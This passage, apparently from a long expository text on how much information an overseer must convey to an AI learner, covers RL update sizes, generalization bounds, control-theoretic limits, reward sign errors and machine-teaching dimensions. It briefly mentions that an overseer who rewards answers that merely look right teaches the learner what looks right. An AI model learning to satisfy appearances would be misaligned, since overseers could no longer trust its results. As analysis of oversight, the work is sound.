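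The counting argument shows that 208 bits can pick out at most 2²⁰⁸ versions of the model, and one of those versions scores 91%. To find it, Morris and colleagues went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, which produced 90,000 rewards, or over 400 for every bit in the update. Someone who already knew the update's 13 numbers could type them in about 20 seconds, but nobody knows them in advance. The size of the update is an upper limit on the information the learner was missing for that score, but finding that information can take far more feedback.

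Training the same 13 numbers helped much less when the model learned from worked solutions, and it reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution does not indicate which of its details matter, so the model has to store all of them. The result also depends on the model, since Llama models needed about ten times as many adjustable numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems.

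A small update also makes it possible to guarantee performance on new problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use the PAC-Bayes approach of the previous section and replace the divergence with the cost of naming the update. For an update of C bits and m training problems, with probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m],

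apart from a small correction for randomness in the model's answers.

They applied this to Qwen3.5-4B in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In each field they trained one copy by reinforcement learning without restricting its updates. They then trained a second copy to imitate the first while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each number to one of five levels. The resulting updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte each. The models with these small updates kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the unrestricted ones. Their guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below their own measured accuracy.

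Under the formula, a guarantee to within 10 points at 95% confidence requires about 8,000 labelled problems for a 208-bit update and about 280,000 for an 8,000-bit update. Testing a finished update takes only about 185 fresh problems, whatever the update's size, because nobody chose the update to fit them. An overseer short of time might therefore do better to keep some judgements for testing than to use them all for training.

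Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured need differently. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pre-training and that later training mostly brings it to the surface. The researchers defined the complexity of a task, at a given score, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with access to the model. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so they searched for short ones, which contained compressed instructions, training examples or adjustments to the model. Their reported lengths are upper bounds and exclude standard software libraries.

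A program of 4,358 bits brought the pre-trained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, where none of the three pre-trained models tested had scored above 29.6% unaided. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Pre-training made these gains possible. The best program found for an Olmo3-7B with random parameters reached only 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pre-trained version.

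| Change | Model and test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 bits | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 76% or 88.2% | 91% | Morris and colleagues |
| 3,136 bits | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, six mathematics tests | 40.3% | 53.2% | Morris and colleagues |
| 4,358 bits | Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | at most 29.6% | 72.2% | Vergara-Browne and colleagues |
| 3,992 bits | Olmo3-7B, English to French | 22.6 BLEU | 34.4 BLEU | Vergara-Browne and colleagues |

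The highest scores required much longer programs. On a test of following instructions, the models needed slightly more than 10 million bits to reach their best results, which would take over 80 working years to supply at one comparison a minute. The smaller SmolLM3 kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After further training by their developers, SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B needed no more than about 10,000 bits to come close to their best scores on either test. But that training included practice material for both tests, which may explain part of the drop in bits needed.

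### Is reinforcement learning starved of information?

Small updates matter to a dispute about how far reinforcement learning can go. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much a model can learn per token in pre-training and in reinforcement learning. In pre-training, each next token reveals up to 16 bits at the start and about 3 bits once the model predicts well. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens, or perhaps a million on long tasks, before it receives a single bit. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information for the same computation.

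The comparison counts all bits equally, whatever they are about. Most of what a model learns by predicting a written solution concerns its wording, such as whether the writer put "hence" or "so", while a reward for the right answer carries information only about success. On this view, reinforcement learning works well because pre-training has already brought the model close to the desired behaviour, and a few bits about success are enough to get it the rest of the way. Reinforcement learning could not teach a model English from nothing, because that would take far more bits than the rewards contain. Morris and colleagues got 91% with rewards and 83% with worked solutions, which fits this account.

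Ord accepts much of this. He notes that the exact wording of a hasty online comment has little value, and that the ratio compares upper limits that training may not reach. The remaining dispute is about breadth. Ord expects reinforcement learning to produce great skill in the areas it covers but fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere, because there are too few bits for every area.

Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence on this by testing each of their four models in the other three fields. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's measured accuracy. The largest gain, 25.9 points, was for the mathematics model on general knowledge. Part of that gain may come from the habit of putting the final answer in a marked box, which both fields required, rather than from breadth. The model trained on database queries, which used a different format,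 did worst on mathematics.

### From mathematics to goals

These measurements mostly concern tasks where a program can check the answer. A learner with enough computing power could solve school mathematics problems without any feedback, just as it could compute the digits of π. But it cannot work out alone that the overseer wants correct answers, prefers them in a box and will wait for long working. This short message may be most of what the 208 bits contain. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may already have the knowledge and only need a change of style, such as writing longer answers.

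A goal would take as few bits to convey only if the learner already considered it fairly likely. Suppose a model has picked up 4,096 equally likely sets of standards from its reading, and the overseer's is one of them. The overseer can then identify it with twelve bits. If the overseer also has a hundred personal preferences, each as likely to go one way as the other, conveying them takes another hundred bits, however much the model has read.

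The overseer's verdicts would also have to match the goal as closely as an answer key matches correct arithmetic. The case for reinforcement learning depends on every bit of reward carrying information about what matters. If the overseer rewards answers that merely look right, the bits are just as informative, but about what looks right to the overseer.

Training would also have to find the right update from those verdicts. The GSM8K experiment used over 400 rewards per bit. At that rate, a person giving one verdict a minute would need 1,500 hours to convey even a 208-bit goal. Nobody has shown whether goals need more or fewer verdicts per bit than arithmetic does.

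Finally, a high average score would have to be good enough. A model that scores 91% still gets about one problem in eleven wrong. The guarantees of Zhu and colleagues also apply only to new cases drawn from the same source as the training problems, so a planner that suits the traveller on ordinary trips may have learned nothing about what they would want in an evacuation.

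## How far one bit can change an outcome

Messages with the same number of bits can have effects of very different sizes. A planner that hears "coast" may book one person's weekend or relocate a company of 10,000 people. Control theory, the study of how to steer a system towards a desired state, offers a way to examine how much one bit can improve the outcome.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Suppose a system starts in an uncertain state X, a controller takes an action A, and the system ends in a state Y. X and A determine the probability of each Y. A policy is blind if the controller chooses A without any information about X, and sighted if A depends on X. Earplugs are blind because they muffle sounds the same way whatever is playing. Noise-cancelling headphones are sighted because they measure the incoming sound and produce its inverse.

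Good control turns many possible starting states into few final ones, so Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured it by the fall in entropy. Their fuller account, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), proves that

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

Here B is the largest entropy reduction any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution, and I(X;A) is the information the action contains about the starting state.

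The proof handles each action separately. When the controller takes action a, it does the same thing as a blind policy that always takes a, but from a narrower range of starting states. Entropy therefore falls by at most B in those cases, and averaging over the actions gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B. Since H(Y) is at least H(Y|A), the total fall is at most H(X) − H(X|A) + B, which is the bound.

In the simplest example, a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the switch cannot make the final position any more predictable, so B is zero. A controller that looks first gets one bit of information and can always make the switch end up off. If it misreads the switch 11% of the time, it gets half a bit of information and removes half a bit of entropy.

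A controller can also waste the information it receives. Suppose a room's temperature varies around the desired level and the thermometer's errors are independent and typically just as large, with both following a normal distribution. Each reading carries half a bit about the room's temperature. If the heating system corrects for the full measured deviation, it replaces the room's error with the thermometer's and gains nothing. It gets the full benefit of the half bit by correcting for half the measured deviation, which halves the variance of the room's error.

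### A guessing game

In another example, a computer picks a string of five binary digits at random and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. A player who sees none of the digits can do no better than to enter a fixed string such as 11111. Then 00000 comes up twice as often as most other strings and 11111 never does, so the entropy of the output is slightly below 5 bits. A player who sees the first few digits can copy them and fill in the rest with ones.

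| Digits seen | Chance of a right guess | Output entropy (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) | Limit from the theorem (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.938 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.851 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.637 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.108 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.829 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The limit starts at 1 because B allows any starting distribution. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, a blind player who always entered 11111 would get 00000 every time and remove one bit.

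The fifth digit alone removes 2.83 bits of entropy. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total fall in entropy but not how much each further bit adds to it.

A harsher version of the game shows why B has to cover every starting distribution. Suppose a wrong guess makes the computer output one of the other 31 strings at random, and the player knows that the computer has picked one of two strings with equal probability. A player who learns which one always gets 00000, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. The best blind player guesses one of the two and ends with an output entropy of 3.48 bits. From this start, one bit of information therefore makes a 3.48-bit difference in output entropy. The theorem still holds, because a blind player who started out certain of the string would add no entropy, which makes B zero and the limit exactly one bit.

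### The password

Wentworth also asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can add. In his version, a system receives a random goal, observes something about its surroundings and acts. He measured optimisation as the mutual information between the goal and the outcome, which is how much someone who saw only the outcome could learn about the goal. Wentworth conjectured that observing N more bits could add at most N bits of optimisation.

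The conjecture is false. Suppose a channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password. If the password is wrong, the receiver gets only zeros. A sender who knows the password conveys a million bits, while one who has to guess succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ and conveys about a billionth of a bit on average. The gain from knowing those 50 bits could be arbitrarily large, since it depends only on the length of the message.

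Knowing one more bit can let a sender convey hundreds more. Suppose a receiver gets a 1,001-bit number only if its last bit matches a hidden coin toss, and otherwise gets zero. A sender who has not seen the coin loses half of all messages and conveys about 500 bits per attempt. A sender who has seen it can set the last bit to match and convey about 1,000.

These examples do not violate the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, though they appear to. Suppose the password protects a store of a million random bits, which anyone with the password can set to zero. A blind controller facing a random password removes about a billionth of a bit of entropy on average. But the theorem's baseline, B, also covers the case in which the password is always the same, and a blind controller that always enters that password removes a million bits. B is therefore a million bits, and the theorem allows a controller with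 50 bits of information to remove up to 1,000,050 bits.

### Steering towards a goal

A more basic drawback of entropy as a measure of success is that a more reliable result scores better even if it is bad. A planner that always books the wrong holiday leaves as little uncertainty about the result as one that always books the right one. Average reward cannot simply replace entropy in the theorem, because the information term would then never matter. Some combination of starting state and action gives the largest average improvement, and a blind policy that starts in that state and always takes that action does at least as well as any sighted policy.

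A theorem proved in 2026 by a research fellow at Dovetail Research, a group that studies the mathematics of agents, avoids both problems. It measures success by the divergence from a goal distribution G, which gives the probability that each outcome should have. Let P be the distribution of outcomes under the sighted policy. Let Q be the distribution if the controller took the same actions equally often but without regard to the state. In its simplest form, the theorem gives

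I(X;A) ≥ D(G‖Q) − D(G‖P) − c,

where c is a correction that disappears when the policy meets the goal exactly. The blind policy now faces the same starting distribution as the sighted one.

The reason is again data processing. Mutual information is the divergence between the way states and actions actually occur together and the way they would occur together by chance. Both then pass through the same world, which cannot increase the divergence, so I(X;A) is at least D(P‖Q). Rewriting D(P‖Q) in terms of the goal gives the right-hand side, with

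c = Σ (G(y) − P(y)) log₂(P(y)/Q(y)).

The theorem itself replaces this sum with a general upper bound.

Suppose it rains half the time, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home. It completes its task only if it goes out suitably equipped, and the goal is to complete the task every time. A blind agent succeeds at most half the time, so it is at least one bit from the goal. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time is 0.014 bits from the goal, and the correction is 0.066 bits. Its actions must therefore contain at least 0.92 bits of information about the weather.

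The older theorem gives no useful bound here. A blind policy of always staying at home always fails, and because that outcome is certain, the policy removes the whole bit of entropy. The successful agent removes only 0.92 bits, because it still fails occasionally. Subtracting 1 from 0.92 gives a negative bound, which rules nothing out.

Under the 2026 theorem, opening the password lock every time requires 50 bits, because a blind guess succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts. This requirement doesn't depend on what the lock protects. In general, a policy that always succeeds needs at least log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the chance of success if it took the same actions blindly. Information therefore limits how often a controller can reach its target, but the consequences of reaching it depend on the environment.

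### The overseer's goal as part of the state

These theorems concern information about the state of the world, whereas an overseer's feedback is about a goal. They apply to oversight once the unknown goal counts as part of the state. The state X then has two parts, the learner's surroundings W and the overseer's target T, and an outcome is a success if it suits the target. The information in the learner's action divides in the same way:

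I(W,T;A) = I(W;A) + I(T;A|W).

The learner can get the first term by studying the world for itself. If feedback is its only other source of information about the target, the second term is at most I(T;F|W), the information the feedback adds to what the learner already knows.

The umbrella calculation also applies to booking a holiday. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to want the coast or the mountains, and the planner can book either or nothing. However much information the planner has about ferries and hotels, it needs at least 0.92 bits from the traveller to book the right kind of holiday 99% of the time.

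Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set up the problem similarly in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Both the environment and the designer's true reward function are unknown at the start. The designer sends a k-bit message, which the agent uses to construct a substitute reward function. The mutual information between the true function and the substitute is at most k bits.

A short message can have a large influence because the learner knows about its environment. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) studied an environment with n states and m possible actions, where every way the environment could work is equally likely at first. They proved that a deterministic policy that is optimal for any non-constant reward function conveys exactly n log m bits about the environment. With 1,000 states and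 four actions, that is 2,000 bits. An overseer who chooses between two reward functions sends one bit, which can change what the learner does in all 1,000 states.

The most dangerous choice of this kind is between a reward function and its negative. A learner that knows everything about the target except its sign is missing one bit, like the planner that could not tell whether a nod meant yes or no. If it guesses the sign wrong, it can do worse than a learner with no information. Marklund and colleagues observe that an agent that maximises the negative of the true reward will typically do far worse than one that maximises a reward function chosen without any information.

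Small error rates can be costly for the same reason. Suppose a learner asks whether to release a new drug, and yes and no are equally likely to be right. An overseer who is wrong 1% of the time conveys only 8% less information than one who is never wrong, as with Shannon's noisy line. If each wrong answer costs £100 million, those errors cost an average of £1 million per decision. A one-word veto can also end a project of any size, so a low bit count is no evidence that oversight is ineffective or that a mistake would be harmless.

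### When a few bits are too few

A short message can have a large effect but carry too little information to make that effect safe. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment and pursues a fixed reward function as well as possible. They call the result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which is higher than what such an agent achieves with an arbitrary reward function and lower than what a policy with no information achieves. An uninformed policy is usually harmless because it is incompetent. For instance, a randomly initialised robot will probably fall over.

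To stay above the threshold, the designer must convey at least

(1/p) · D(Bern(V)‖Bern(b))

bits. Here Bern(x) is a yes-or-no variable that comes up yes with probability x, and b is the average true reward from pursuing the best uninformed reward function, plus half a standard deviation. The divergence grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The other factor, 1/p, is there because that outcome may turn out to be impossible to reach. If even the most reachable outcome is attainable with probability p on average, the designer needs a list of roughly 1/p safe outcomes. With V = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits.

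The result assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is. Human preferences rarely have this property. The traveller's twenty either-or preferences, which can be conveyed in 20 bits, determine the value of more than a million holidays. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the number of bits would often remain enormous. But they treat the groups as independent, which excludes any rule that applies across them, such as that more deaths are worse than fewer. How much an overseer has to convey therefore depends heavily on whether a few such rules capture what it wants.

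The same paper proves that even a very short message can help an agent whose abilities are limited. If the agent must stay close to the best uninformed policies, and some of those turn out to be better than others, then for any positive number of bits there is a reward function that improves on acting without information. The theorem does not establish the size of the improvement. Marklund and colleagues also expect a designer to need less information at the start if the agent can ask questions and the designer can correct the reward function during the work.

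## Teaching with well-chosen examples

In most of the calculations so far, the learner asked the questions and the overseer answered. An overseer who knows what it wants can often convey it faster by choosing the examples itself. Suppose a traveller will pay for any hotel room up to some limit, and prices run from £1 to £1,000 in whole pounds. If the limit is £180, the traveller can tell the planner that £180 is fine and £181 is too much, which rules out every other limit.

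The planner started with 1,001 possible limits, since the traveller might accept every price or none. If it halved the range with each question about a price, it would need ten answers. If it watched the traveller accept or reject prices picked at random, it would see an average of 1,500 before both £180 and £181 had come up, though far fewer random prices would give a rough estimate. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, gives the learner's error as about 1/m after m random examples and about 1/2ᵐ after m questions of its own choosing.

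Two labels carry at most two bits, but identifying one of 1,001 possible limits takes about ten. The traveller conveys the rest by choosing which prices to label. When the planner picks the prices, it learns nothing new about the limit from that choice.

### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied how many examples a helpful teacher needs. A teaching set for a target is a set of labelled examples that no other target in the class fits. Write TS(c, C) for the size of the smallest teaching set for target c in class C. The teaching dimension is the size needed for the hardest target:

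TD(C) = max TS(c, C), the maximum running over the targets c in C.

The number of examples needed to teach a rule can be small even when there are very many possible rules. Suppose a bank flags payments whose amount, time of day and distance from the customer's home all fall within certain ranges. The rule is a box in three dimensions, and eight examples teach it: two flagged payments at opposite corners of the box, and six unflagged payments, one just outside each face. The number stays at eight however finely the bank measures each quantity. A lender who requires five out of a hundred possible conditions can teach the rule with six examples: an approved applicant who meets only those five conditions, and five rejected applicants who each lack a different one of the five but meet the other four. There are about 75 million ways to choose five conditions from a hundred, so a learner that asked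 yes-or-no questions would need at least 27 answers in the worst case, even if it knew that the lender had five conditions.

Some simple classes are hard to teach. Suppose the traveller is allergic to at most one of 1,000 foods. "Peanuts are unsafe" is a teaching set for a peanut allergy. A traveller with no allergy has to label all 1,000 foods as safe, because each label rules out only one possible allergy. The teaching dimension is therefore 1,000, the highest possible for a class of 1,001 targets. If the planner already knew that the traveller had one of these allergies, the teaching dimension would be 1.

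Asking about one food at a time would not help the planner, since Goldman and Kearns show that this takes at least as many questions as the teaching dimension. In an ordinary conversation the traveller could say "I have no allergies", but in this model the traveller can only label single cases.

The number of random examples a learner needs to reach an error rate of ε grows roughly as d/ε, where d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of cases that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for allergies, because no rule marks two foods as unsafe, and 1 for price limits, because no rule accepts £300 and rejects £200. A planner that assumes there is no allergy is right about at least 999 foods out of 1,000 before it sees any examples. The teaching dimension instead counts the examples needed to be right about every food, which matters because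 a single mistake could cause an allergic reaction.

The VC dimension can also be larger than the teaching dimension. Suppose each of 1,024 clients has a favourite dish that nobody else would order, and no two clients give the same answers to ten either-or questions. One example, the favourite dish, identifies the client, so the teaching dimension is 1. The VC dimension is 10, because the clients' answers to the ten questions cover every possible pattern.

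### Learners that reason about the teacher

Waiters do not expect diners without allergies to go through the menu declaring each dish safe. They assume that a diner with an allergy would have mentioned it. Recursive teaching turns this kind of reasoning into a procedure. Teacher and learner sort the targets into layers, starting with those that have the smallest teaching sets in the whole class. They set these aside, find the targets with the smallest teaching sets among the rest, and continue until none are left. The teacher then has to distinguish its target only from others in the same layer and in later ones. If Cₜ is what remains after t layers, the recursive teaching dimension is

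RTD(C) = maxₜ min TS(c, Cₜ), the minimum running over the targets c in Cₜ.

Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015) apply this to the class that the allergies illustrate in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*. The 1,000 single allergies form the first layer, and each needs one example. The only remaining target is "no allergy", which needs no examples, so the recursive teaching dimension is 1.

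Each price limit also needs only one example. The easiest limits to teach are £0 ("£1 is too much") and £1,000 ("£1,000 is fine"). Once those are set aside, £1 and £999 become the easiest, and so on inwards until only £500 is left.

Preference-based teaching reaches the same result more naturally. The learner ranks the targets and chooses the highest-ranked one that fits the examples, so the teacher can ignore any target ranked below the right one. For example, a planner that assumes the highest limit not yet ruled out would conclude from "£181 is too much" that the limit is £180. A planner that prefers "no allergy" to any allergy needs no examples from a traveller without allergies. According to Simon (2025), in *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs*, the best ranking gives the same dimension as recursive teaching when the class is finite.

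These learners treat silence as evidence, and the teacher has to know this. If the traveller has a peanut allergy but doesn't mention it because they expect the planner to ask, the planner concludes that there is no allergy. A full set of 1,000 labels would have prevented that mistake.

Reasoning about the teacher does not help with every class. If the traveller has twenty unrelated either-or preferences and each example reveals one of them, each of the 2²⁰ possible goals needs twenty examples. The goals therefore form a single layer, so the recursive teaching dimension is 20.

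### Private codes

Suppose the traveller with ten either-or preferences can label any of 1,024 numbered hotels, one for each possible goal, as suitable or unsuitable. The traveller and the planner could agree in advance that the labelled hotel's number, written in binary, gives the ten preferences. One example would then convey the goal, and the label would hardly matter. Researchers call this collusion. If it were allowed, the number of examples needed would mostly measure how well the two sides had designed their code.

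Goldman and Kearns exclude collusion by requiring a teaching set to work for any learner that fits the examples, so the teacher cannot rely on a code shared with the learner. Recursive and preference-based teaching let the teacher and learner agree on an order of targets, but the learner must still choose a target that fits the labels. Additional correctly labeled examples can rule out other targets but never the right one, so they cannot change a correct conclusion.

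In 1996 Goldman and Mathias made this last property the general test for collusion. Once the learner has reached the right target, further true examples must not change its answer. The hotel code can easily fail this test. Suppose goals 17 and 300 agree on the label for hotel 17 and also on the label for hotel 300. A planner that sees both labels has received the code for both goals, but it can settle on at most one. If the other goal is the right one, the extra true label has changed the planner's answer from right to wrong.

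No-clash teaching forbids this situation. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) defines it as requiring that no two targets both fit the combined examples of their two teaching sets. If two targets did, a learner that saw the combined examples would have to settle on both. Under this rule, at most one target can fit all the examples the learner has seen and also have its whole teaching set among them, so the learner can safely choose that one. No-clash teaching therefore needs the fewest examples of any method that passes the test, at least when the teacher sends them all at once.

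It can even halve the number of examples needed to teach independent preferences. Suppose a traveller wants either the coast or the mountains, and either a hotel or a tent. The teacher and learner could agree on the following examples.

| Goal | Example sent |
|---|---|
| Coast and hotel | "Coast" |
| Coast and tent | "Tent" |
| Mountains and tent | "Mountains" |
| Mountains and hotel | "Hotel" |

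The goal "coast and hotel" fits the example used for "mountains and hotel", but "mountains and hotel" does not fit the example "coast", so the two goals do not clash. None of the other pairs clash either. One example therefore conveys two preferences, with one bit in the label and another in the choice of which preference to mention.

Grouping twenty preferences into ten pairs reduces the number of examples to ten, and no scheme that passes the test can reduce it further. If two goals differ on one preference, only an example about that preference can separate them, so at least one of their teaching sets must contain it. Each goal differs from twenty others in this way. Even if only one teaching set in each such pair of goals contains the required example, the average is still ten examples per goal.

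| Class | Number of targets | VC dimension | Teaching dimension | Recursive or preference-based | No-clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limit among 1,000 prices | 1,001 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| At most one allergy among 1,000 foods | 1,001 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Twenty independent preferences | 2²⁰ | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The coast-and-tent scheme still looks much like a private code. A planner that has not learned it would not know that "hotel" also means the traveller wants mountains. An overseer can use a code to convey the goal, but the learner might not share that code or might follow a slightly different one, as with the mismatched rankings that Juba and colleagues describe. The original teaching dimension gives the largest numbers in the table because it assumes the least about the learner.

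### How many targets k examples can name

Two targets cannot share a teaching set in any of these models. The number of targets is therefore at most the number of different sets of k or fewer labelled examples. With n cases to choose from, that is

Σ C(n,i) 2ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. For 1,000 cases, one example can name at most 2,001 targets and two examples about 2 million.

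Recursive teaching has a tighter limit, which Simon gives as the same sum without the factor 2ⁱ. This allows at most 1,001 targets with one example per target and 500,501 with two. The price limits and the allergies each have 1,001 targets, the maximum for one example.

An example can therefore convey far more than the single bit in its label. To identify one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ targets by labelling some of a million cases, an overseer needs at least 62 examples, compared with 1,000 answers to yes-or-no questions. This minimum comes only from counting the possible messages. To get close to it, the overseer would have to find the right cases to label, and the class of targets would need enough structure for such small teaching sets to exist.

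### The link with VC dimension

The same sum, with d in place of k, limits the size of any class with VC dimension d. This suggests that a class that is easy to learn from random examples may also be easy to teach. The allergy example shows that this isn't always true when the original teaching dimension is the measure of teaching difficulty, but it might be true for the recursive teaching dimension.

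The simplest upper bound on the recursive teaching dimension is log₂|C|, where |C| is the number of targets. Any case on which the targets disagree splits them into two groups, and keeping the smaller group at least halves the number of targets. Repeating this leaves one target after at most log₂|C| steps, and the labelled cases form a teaching set for it. The same argument works for every later layer.

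Moran and colleagues replaced log₂|C| with a bound of order d2ᵈ log log|C|, which is far smaller when the class is huge and d is small. In 2016 other researchers removed the size of the class altogether, with a bound of d2ᵈ⁺¹. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, then proved that

RTD(C) ≤ 39.3752d² − 3.6330d.

For d = 10, this lowered the bound from 20,480 examples to 3,901. (For d below 8, the exponential bound is still the smaller one.)

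Hu and colleagues measure a class by how many label patterns it can produce on any x cases. They show that raising x by one adds a number of examples roughly proportional to x. Summing these additions until x reaches a fixed multiple of d gives a total of order d². A linear bound would require each step to add at most a constant number of examples if proved this way, and they could not prove that.

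These bounds do not help much with classes of ordinary size. For a class of 2²⁰ targets, the logarithmic bound is 20 examples, well below the quadratic bound for any d. At d = 10, the quadratic bound is the lower of the two only when the class has more than 2³⁹⁰ targets. The bounds are mainly of theoretical interest, since they show that the number of examples need not grow with the size of the class.

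Simon and Zilles (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked whether the recursive teaching dimension is always at most a constant times the VC dimension. If so, teaching a target exactly would never be much harder than learning it approximately from random examples. Hu and colleagues cite classes where the ratio reaches 5/3, so the constant would have to be at least that large. They also found that random classes almost always have a recursive teaching dimension below their VC dimension, so any counterexample must be unusual. Simon proved such a bound for two families of classes built from graphs (networks of points and links), where the two dimensions differ by at most 1. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) adds a family with a bound of 2d + 2.

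The conjecture applies only to finite classes. Moran and colleagues point out that if prices could be any fraction, the class of price limits would still have a VC dimension of 1, but no limit would have a finite teaching set. Between any two prices there would be another limit that fits the same examples.

The conjecture remained open in late 2026, although AI had made progress on a related problem. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies how few examples one can keep from a long labelled list and still recover every label on it. The best previous bound for all classes was exponential in d. An AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first found a bound of order d¹⁶, then lowered it in several steps to d² log² d, without hints and for about $344. Simon expects progress on either problem to help with the other, but Cai and colleagues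 still give Hu's quadratic bound as the known result for recursive teaching. The linear bound for compression is also unproved, as *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026) notes.

A similar question is whether the no-clash dimension can exceed the VC dimension, d. Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, announced a proof that it cannot, but their argument cannot be right. It sets targets aside in rounds and gives each one d examples that separate it from all those remaining. This would also be a recursive teaching plan, so the recursive teaching dimension could never exceed the VC dimension, but in some classes it is 5/3 times as large. Khazaliya and Kuske treated the question as open in October 2026.

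### Teachers with limits of their own

We have assumed so far that the teacher can easily find the best examples, which is a strong assumption about a weak overseer. Each example rules out some rivals of the right target, and a teaching set has to rule out all of them. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest teaching set is equivalent to set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every object. Here the objects are the rival targets, and each example corresponds to the set of rivals it rules out. Set cover is NP-hard, so a method that solved it quickly in every instance would prove that P = NP.

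An overseer that doesn't need the smallest possible set of examples can repeatedly choose the one that rules out the most remaining rivals. With a million rivals, this method needs at most about 14 times as many examples as the smallest possible set. But it requires comparing every case with every remaining rival, which is impossible if there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them. The lender's rule has a simple structure, so it can write down its six examples without this search. The learner may have enough computing power to do the search, but it does not know the target that the examples must identify.

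The overseer may also not know which rules the learner is considering. Suppose the learner is choosing between the right rule and a wrong one that differs from it on a single case out of 1,000. A teacher who knows both rules can send that one case, but a teacher who knows only the right rule has to go through about 500 cases on average before reaching it. In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) prove that a teacher can do no better than send random examples if they know neither the learner's possible rules nor how it represents them, and cannot interact with it.

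Interaction helps a great deal. In the method of Dasgupta and colleagues, each of the m cases has a random threshold and a weight that starts at 1/m. The learner shows the teacher a rule that fits all the examples so far, and the teacher finds all the cases that the rule gets wrong. If these cases have a total weight below 1, the teacher doubles their weights until the total is at least 1. It then sends the correct labels for those whose weights have passed their thresholds, and the learner produces a new rule. The more often the learner gets a case wrong, the more likely the teacher is to send it.

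Suppose the smallest teaching set has t examples and the learner has at most N possible rules. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner reaches the right rule, and the average number of examples is at most

(1 + t log₂ 2m) ln(N/δ).

The bound depends on t, the size of the smallest teaching set, because every wrong rule makes a mistake on at least one case in that set. Each doubling step therefore doubles the weight of at least one of those t cases. A weight that starts at 1/m can double at most log₂ 2m times, so there are at most t log₂ 2m doubling steps.

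With a million possible hotel prices, t is 2 and N is about a million. For a 5% chance of failure, the teacher sends at most about 720 examples on average, over no more than 42 rounds. A teacher who knew that the learner was considering only price limits would need just two examples. But 720 is still a tiny fraction of a million, and the same method would work for a learner considering quite different rules. The method requires a learner that can represent the right rule and always fits the examples, so a single wrong label could make the learner reject the right rule.

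The overseer has to do much more work than the number of examples suggests, because finding every mistake in the learner's current rule requires knowing the right label for all million cases. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate their method by shrinking existing training sets, which are already labeled. For an overseer short of time, the method reduces the number of examples it has to send but not the number it has to judge. The overseer could check only a random sample of the learner's labels, but this would mostly reveal common mistakes. If the planner has missed one allergy among 1,000 foods, a check of 100 foods has a 10% chance of finding it.

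## Teaching and testing a reward function

The teaching sets in the previous section conveyed rules that sort single cases into yes and no. A traveller choosing a holiday also has to weigh one good thing against another, such as more sunshine against a shorter journey. Researchers often represent such trade-offs as a reward function that adds up the features of an outcome, each multiplied by a weight:

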